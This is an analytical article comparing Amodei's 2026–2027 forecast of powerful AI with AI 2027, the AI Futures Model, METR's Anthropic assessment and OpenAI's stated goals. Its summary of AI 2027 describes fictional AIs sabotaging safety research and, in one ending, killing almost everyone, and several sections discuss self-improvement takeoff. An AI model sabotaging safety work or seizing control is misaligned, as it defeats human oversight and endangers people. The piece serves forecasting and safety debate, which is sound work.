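# Dario Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by 2026–2027, compared with AI 2027, other lab leaders and expert surveys

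## What Amodei predicts and on what grounds

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He worked in biology and neuroscience before turning to AI, and led research at OpenAI before leaving with colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. Since October 2024 he has said in essays, interviews and company documents that what he calls "powerful AI" may be only a few years off, and he has usually named 2026 or 2027.

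Nobody can check a forecast of this kind without knowing the milestone, the date and the probability. Two people may both predict "AGI by 2028" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work) and mean quite different machines. They may also mean different things by the date. One may be naming the single most likely year, the mode. The other may be naming the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. For technologies that could come soon but could also take decades, the two come apart, as in this invented forecast:

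| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 14% | 49% |
| 2029 | 10% | 59% |
| 2030 | 8% | 67% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving 65% odds that the event won't happen that year. Amodei often doesn't make clear whether the dates he gives are modes or medians.

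### The definition of powerful AI

The milestone itself is fairly well specified. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 on the benefits AI might bring, avoids the term AGI, which he dislikes, and describes a system that would probably resemble today's large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and would have these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch.
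- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. With these it can order materials or direct an experiment, and it does such things better than the most capable humans alive.
- It takes on jobs lasting hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
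- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei took the number of copies from the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A system must have all the properties in his definition at once, so powerful AI arrives only when the last of them is achieved. The requirement to outdo the world's best people at every kind of remote work allows hardly any weak spots, although the one covering "most relevant fields" allows some. Running millions of copies depends on chips and electricity as much as on the model's intelligence.

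### The dated statements

In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer, and then set the question of timing aside. He gave an earliest date but no central estimate. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, interpreted his caveat as an admission that he had no clear timeline.

Three months later, Amodei gave a more definite forecast in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written just after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled the stock market. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Taken literally, this is a lower bar, since a system can beat almost everyone and still fall short of a Nobel laureate. But a few lines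 later he applied the "geniuses" phrase to the same systems, so he seems to have had one milestone in mind. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he gave interviewers similar dates and acknowledged that it could take longer.

In his statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Amodei predicted that the "country of geniuses" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company gave a narrower range than any in Amodei's own essays and dropped the word "possibly".

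Amodei's next full statement, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), repeated the 2024 definition almost word for word and put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out". Later in the essay, he gave it a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, without attaching percentages. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years and had a roughly fifty-fifty hunch that it would take one to three. If the even odds cover all three years, his median could be as late as early 2029. That is later than "2026 or 2027", and the difference is similar to the gap between mode and median in the table above.

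By June 2026 the forecast had become conditional. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the historical trends held "for only a year or two longer". In September he argued for a slower pace. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he believed that even an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He gave no new date. His argument assumes that those levels are close and that the industry can influence when it reaches them. A forecast based only on extrapolating a trend does not account for that influence.

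In the amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold set in its safety policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company reaches this threshold once AI's help with research makes capabilities advance twice as fast. This is a different milestone from powerful AI. Anthropic amended the filing again on November 10, 2026, and declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It had not observed the doubling in current models. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said that this model does not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

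### Whether the forecast has slipped

Amodei gave several of these forecasts as a length of time from the day he spoke, so comparing them requires converting them to calendar dates.

| Stated | Wording, in brief | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | As early as 2026 | 2026 onward, no upper end |
| January 2025 | Most likely 2026–2027 | January 2026 to December 2027 |
| March 2025 (Anthropic) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About October 2026 to March 2027 |
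| January 2026 | Decent chance in 1–2 years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| June 2026 | Likely if trends hold 1–2 more years | June 2027 to June 2028 |

Amodei's forecast has slipped by about a year. The middle of his window was the end of 2026 in the January 2025 essay and the end of 2027 in the June 2026 essay. Over those seventeen months, the expected wait shrank by only about six months, from two years to one and a half. The comparison is rough, because "most likely", "decent chance" and "likely if" express different degrees of confidence. Every window still includes part of 2027, and a one-year slip is small for a technology that many people expected to be decades away. The date Anthropic gave in March 2025 is more doubtful, because only about four months remain and Amodei was still asking for another year or two of scaling in June.

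### Why he expects it soon

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve smoothly and predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Amodei and several later co-founders of Anthropic were among the first to document the pattern, while at OpenAI. In the DeepSeek essay Amodei illustrates it with made-up round numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending buys the same 20 points, so that

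score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(training cost in millions of dollars).

Better algorithms and hardware shift the whole curve. An innovation that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress alone raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year. In January 2025 he guessed that the total, including hardware, was about 4. On a flat budget, the formula turns a factor of 4 into 12 points a year (20 × log₁₀ 4), compared with 4.5 points for the older estimate. Budgets have also grown. Amodei argues that companies put every saving into a bigger training run because a smarter model is worth so much.

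From 2020 to 2023 developers mostly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began adding a second stage that used reinforcement learning to teach step-by-step reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Spending on this stage was still tiny when Amodei wrote, and raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Developers could therefore increase it tenfold several more times before it cost as much as pretraining. Amodei specified that the gains had appeared in mathematics, coding competitions and similar tasks with answers that a computer can check.

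The last step is AI that speeds up AI development. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that Claude was producing much of Anthropic's code and already accelerating work on its successors, and that one generation of models might build the next by itself within one to two years. He therefore thinks the trend line probably underestimates the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), an industry writer who read the company's prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that using AI to improve AI, or "closing the loop", is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

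The best-supported part of Amodei's argument is the smooth improvement, which has more than a decade of data behind it, though he says himself that it is not certain to continue. The weak point is the step from the curve to the date. A scaling law predicts test scores, not when a system will become smarter than a Nobel laureate at biology or able to run a project for three weeks. Placing those abilities on the curve takes judgement, and Amodei acknowledges this when he writes of an intuition, formed by watching progress from inside the company, that he assumes to be at least somewhat correct. Reinforcement learning raises a related doubt, because there is no answer key for a good novel or a sound choice of research direction.

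The evidence on the feedback loop got stronger during 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. That is a large effect, but still far from a generation of models that builds its successor unaided.

Amodei is much more cautious about how quickly powerful AI will change the world once it arrives. In the 2024 essay, he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and lists what would slow it down. Cells and laboratory animals take time to grow, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists are short of data more than ideas. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and clinical trials, laws and habits change slowly. He therefore allows five to ten years after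 powerful AI arrives for large gains in medicine and other fields, though he expects intelligence to find ways around some of these obstacles over time. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he uses the same distinction between AI's arrival and its effects to explain how AI "more capable than everyone" could be one to two years away while the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs takes one to five.

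These limits apply to the impact of powerful AI, so stable employment figures would not by themselves refute the forecast of when it will arrive. But one of the physical constraints Amodei lists, the building of hardware, may also affect the arrival date. AI research depends on hardware, so a chip shortage could slow the feedback loop however capable the models become.

### Two checks on the record

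The most direct challenge to Anthropic's date came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a post on its blog in late 2025, Greenblatt took the "late 2026 or early 2027" prediction literally and gave it a single-digit percentage chance of coming true. He argued that, at the rate of progress visible at the time, AI would still be far from doing the weeks of independent, expert work that the definition requires.

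Events in the year since have supported Amodei's account of the process more than Anthropic's date. AI did begin to speed up AI research noticeably, roughly as he had described. But a company about to build powerful AI would hardly need to rely on expected future models to show that its research pace had doubled, so Greenblatt's low estimate for early 2027 looks right.

In March 2025 Amodei made a smaller prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's own products. The prediction therefore came true at one unusually keen company, though perhaps a few months late. It did not come true for the software industry as a whole. Even in June 2026, Amodei claimed only that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies.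 He was right about the direction but seems to have assumed that other companies would move as fast as his own. A forecaster inside a leading lab could easily make the same mistake about powerful AI.

The share of code written by AI is a loose measure of how much engineering work it does, because engineers also test, deploy, manage computing resources and decide what to build. Amodei himself distinguishes writing all the code from doing an engineer's whole job. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he repeated the stronger claim, that AI would take over the work of software engineers within a year.

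### The definition against the systems of December 2026

Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026) reports that they are up to 30% faster than the previous versions, at 20% lower cost. How much of Amodei's definition do systems of this generation meet?

AI models already meet much of the raw-intelligence part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. They are "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in some fields, while in others the question is undecided. In January 2026 he said only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. They now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they fully meet his mathematical example. They are close to meeting it in programming too, where Claude Opus 4.5, a model from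 late 2025, had already outscored every human candidate on an engineering test that Anthropic gives to job applicants. Their ability to write extremely good novels is harder to assess because there is no agreed way to judge them, and in biology the proof would be discoveries that take years to confirm.

The interfaces largely exist. Today's models browse the web, operate a computer, and write to people or to other programs. The definition also requires them to do all of this better than the most capable humans. No public evidence shows that they do, so that half of the property looks unmet.

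AI models can already do some work independently. In January Amodei cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person about four hours, succeeding half the time. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Doing weeks of work across many fields as reliably as a smart employee would be another large step, since an employee is expected to succeed far more than half the time.

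Controlling laboratory equipment or robots through a computer is a modest requirement as Amodei words it, and current systems can do it where someone has connected the equipment. Copies of a model also already work in teams. Outsiders cannot tell whether the machines that trained a leading model could run millions of copies at 10 times human speed, because the companies do not publish the figures.

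The pace of Anthropic's AI research is also an indirect test of the whole definition. Anthropic would surely set a country of geniuses to work on AI research first, and millions of tireless researchers better than any Nobel laureate ought to more than double its pace, unless a shortage of chips held them back. Anthropic's own assessment is that Mythos 5.2 does not even double it. The laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, but there is little public evidence about those.

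## AI 2027 and its authors' forecasting model

Amodei has given dates and a mechanism, but no step-by-step account of how powerful AI would arrive. The best-known attempt at one comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research during 2027 and ends up with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The other authors are Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They meant the scenario as a prediction, though they expected many of its details to be wrong.

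The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year. Kokotajlo later explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that his median had been 2028 and Lifland's had been in the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's drafts, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working. They kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI moves faster in it than in about four out of five plausible futures.

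### From automated coding to superintelligence

In AI 2027's scenario, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Early in 2026, OpenBrain's AIs make its software progress 1.5 times as fast as people alone could manage. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as a system that does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Software progress is then about four times as fast as with people alone, limited by the scarce computing power that experiments still need. In September the company has a superhuman AI researcher, defined the same way but compared with the best human researcher, and it makes roughly a year's worth of software progress every week. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

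Meanwhile, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and, with some luck, humans keep control.

The AI 2027 team settled on 2027 before it finished its timelines model. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing in 2024. Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things other than long projects, and that companies mainly needed to train it for those. The team finished the model late, when moving the story to another year would have taken a lot of work, so it mostly used the model to explain its reasoning.

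### The first model and titotal's critique

That first model extrapolated METR's time horizons. An AI with a time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Each forecaster chose the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, then calculated when the trend would reach it. Lifland chose ten years of human work, while a colleague chose six weeks.

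The forecasters gave about 40% probability each to two shapes of curve. In the exponential version the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. In the "superexponential" version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out in June 2025 where the second curve leads. As titotal (2025) explains in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and so on, which means that n doublings take

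t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t approaches 45 months without passing it. On this curve, infinitely many doublings therefore occur in less than four years, whatever the starting point. An AI that could initially do only nanosecond-long tasks would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the threshold were a trillion years.

On this curve, the forecast depended heavily on the 10% figure and hardly at all on evidence about what AI could already do, but the forecasters gave the 10% figure a single value with no uncertainty range. titotal also doubted the argument for the curve. The team thought that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long ones, because it takes fewer new skills. titotal replied that language models learn from examples, and that there are far more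 examples of short tasks than of long ones.

Lifland accepted some of these points and changed the model, adding uncertainty about the 10%. He still considered it the least bad model available and thought publishing it was useful because others could criticise it and build on it. The team also kept the idea of a faster-than-exponential trend. They argue that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually become steeper than an exponential. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that chess computers are superhuman without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo replied that a plain exponential with a lower threshold was also a reasonable view.

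titotal's criticism of the structure holds up well, though it does not show that 2027 was the wrong year. Lifland himself had trusted his instinct over the model. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030, which by the end of 2025 he thought was closer to the truth.

### How the later model produces a date

The team explained its replacement, the AI Futures Model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model has three stages:

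1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.
2. AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
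3. AI improves itself until it becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and then superintelligence.

The model estimates the date of the first stage by extending the time-horizon trend to a chosen threshold. It slows the projected growth if the supply of chips and researchers grows more slowly, and speeds it up as AI accelerates its own development. The last stage could take months or many years. New ideas get harder to find as research advances, but the AIs also get better at finding them. If the AIs' improvement outweighs the added difficulty, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last.

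With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. The date moved mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it, and little of the change came from new evidence.

The threshold remained largely a guess. Lifland set it at a time horizon of about 125 years, and Kokotajlo set it at three years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his threshold to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

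By August 2026 the team had found a starting point it liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding speedup, meaning how many times faster software engineers at leading AI companies work when they have AI. A speedup of 1 means no help at all, so they track the speedup minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

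| Quantity | Speedup | Speedup minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 2 | 1 |
| Automated Coder | 20 | 19 |

Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation well. Anthropic's employees estimated in April that they worked four times as fast with AI, whereas a METR study had measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from a speedup of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound, the calculation gives spring 2030. Keeping the speedup of 2 but using the 3.5-month doubling time that the team derived from the employee surveys gives November 2027. Kokotajlo's overall median was also November 2027, because in the full model the doublings get faster as AI does more of the work.

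### The authors' own grades

The scenario contained enough specific predictions for its authors to mark their own work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. After more data came in, they revised this to about 75% in July. The overall figure hides large differences:

- The authors expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score was 74.5%.
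- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as in a central run of the original model. They grew only two-thirds as fast as in the graph that the team first published, which contained an error.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each one equally, instead of grouping them by category, already gave 75% in February. At a constant 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* widened the estimate to 70–90% and calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75%.

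### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of this evidence came from public benchmarks and employees' opinions of their own productivity. METR gathered more direct evidence in the autumn of 2026. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessors interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the assessors did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

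METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

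Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, reported in Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress speeding up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

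Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

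A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

### The November 2026 forecast

METR's findings changed the AI 2027 team's forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Giving AI credit for 80% of the extra speed produces the same number:

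1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The authors judged this to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's multipliers cover only software, so 1.7 for overall progress corresponds to a larger number there. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November. But how surprising this is depends on which of METR's estimates is right. With 1.4 instead of 1.9, the formula gives only about 1.3.

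Speeding up overall AI progress requires a much larger speedup in research labour. Cotra works through the case in which AI doubles the overall pace. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, so software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to a factor of 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at a factor of about 12.

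Lifland and colleagues used several methods to project when SAR will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the team's model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November, the median was February 2027. Most of these methods use data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

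All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

| Stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff to superhuman AI | 2028 | Early 2030s |
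| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The dates before November 2026 are medians with wide ranges. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one only after October 2070. The last change is bigger than it looks in the table, because SAR is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. Until November, even Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

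TED-AI is the more doubtful part of the new forecast. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with longer timelines accept that this could happen soon but expect a lack of data to hold AI back in other fields, so METR's results give them no reason to change their minds.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the feedback loop will probably be weaker than Kokotajlo expects. The two discussed this in November on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the stock of chips stays fixed and there is little new real-world data, but AIs keep finding more efficient ways to use both. Each improvement makes the AIs better at finding the next one, until perhaps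 ten years of progress take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance within three years. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating AI research completely, and he puts the probability of this happening in 2027 slightly above 50%. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, would disappear fairly quickly.

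METR's assessment supports the first part of this answer much better than the second. METR measured a company whose computing power was still growing, so the assessment cannot show how far software alone would advance AI with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration at Anthropic. The AI 2027 team has also been divided or unsure about this step. In December 2025 Lifland gave only a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three. Erdil's range looks somewhat low now that AI has begun to speed up research this much, but there is still little evidence for Kokotajlo's "more than 50%".

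### How this compares with Amodei's forecast

Kokotajlo and his co-authors use Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe what OpenBrain has in June 2027. Of their formal milestones, TED-AI is the closest to his powerful AI. Both require AI to surpass top experts across a very wide range of work, though Amodei also requires millions of fast copies. SAR and the Automated Coder come before TED-AI, so forecasting SAR in 2027 does not amount to forecasting powerful AI that year.

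Amodei starts from the long trend of smooth improvement and treats AI's contribution to research as a reason progress may be even faster. The AI 2027 team's forecast depends mostly on that contribution, and without it their dates would be years later. They also expect the physical world to change much sooner than Amodei does. In their scenario, robots are building more robots in 2028, while Amodei allows five to ten years after powerful AI arrives for large gains in medicine.

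When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median forecasts were later than 2026–2027, which Amodei called most likely, but the order has since reversed. The team now gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance by the end of 2027, whereas Amodei's hunch in February 2026 was even odds within one to three years, which could mean as late as early 2029. The team could use METR's findings, which came out nine months after he gave those odds. Its forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and Amodei has argued since September that the industry should slow down.

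## What other lab leaders predict

Like Amodei, the heads of rival AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results, and their staff use AI all day. Their forecasts still differ by years, partly because most of them predict AGI and each defines it differently.

### OpenAI's definitions and targets

OpenAI's official definition of AGI, from its 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). The company also uses a looser definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

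The charter's standard is in some ways lower than Amodei's. It requires AI to outperform the people who do the work, most of whom aren't Nobel laureates, and it doesn't require millions of fast copies. But because a lot of valuable work is physical, an AI without a body could be powerful AI in Amodei's sense and still not meet the charter's standard.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman expected systems that could come up with novel insights in 2026 and thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The prediction for 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics. Altman gave no date for AGI there, but he described the use of AI in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", so he was relying on the same feedback loop as Amodei. In September 2025, he put AI smarter than people at 2030 at the latest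 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*), while Amodei's most likely years at the time were 2026 and 2027.

A month later, OpenAI announced more specific goals. Altman said in a livestream that the company aimed to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Harvey (2025) explains in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the automated researcher would handle entire projects by itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said that the main difference between the two was how long they could work independently, and that intelligence mattered less. OpenAI attached no probability to either target.

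OpenAI has since softened the wording of its 2028 goal. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), the company's June 2026 plan, says that by March 2028 AI systems working with OpenAI's staff may be doing "a significant fraction" of its research. A company could reach that point while people still ran every project. In September OpenAI again spoke of an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but one that works under human supervision. Both versions of the goal are easier to meet than the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, because neither requires AI to outdo the best human researchers.

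### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The supporting figures are mostly about how much the staff use AI:

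- In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' running time for every day of human work. Before June the ratio had been below 1.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.
- Researchers ran more experiments each in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

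*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. That description overstates the figure, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these numbers.

Agents' success rate rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Researchers still gave agents very little high-level planning to do. These results fit OpenAI's definition, because an intern works under direction. But OpenAI published no comparable success rate for tasks lasting several days, the hardest part of that definition. It probably met the goal in a loose sense, but outsiders can't check whether it met the goal in the strict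 sense.

### How AGI can be here, near and irrelevant

In the summer of 2026 Altman and his colleagues made several statements about AGI that are hard to reconcile:

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Altman | We are now "in the singularity" |
| August | Altman | OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 |
| September 1 | Altman | AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term" |
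| September 3 | Greg Brockman, president | "We are now in the AGI era" |

The singularity usually means the point at which technology improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI had begun to improve itself. Altman gave the August forecast to TIME magazine. That forecast has the clearest deadline of the four forecasts, but it would be hard to prove wrong because only OpenAI can see its internal systems and Altman decides what he would call AGI.

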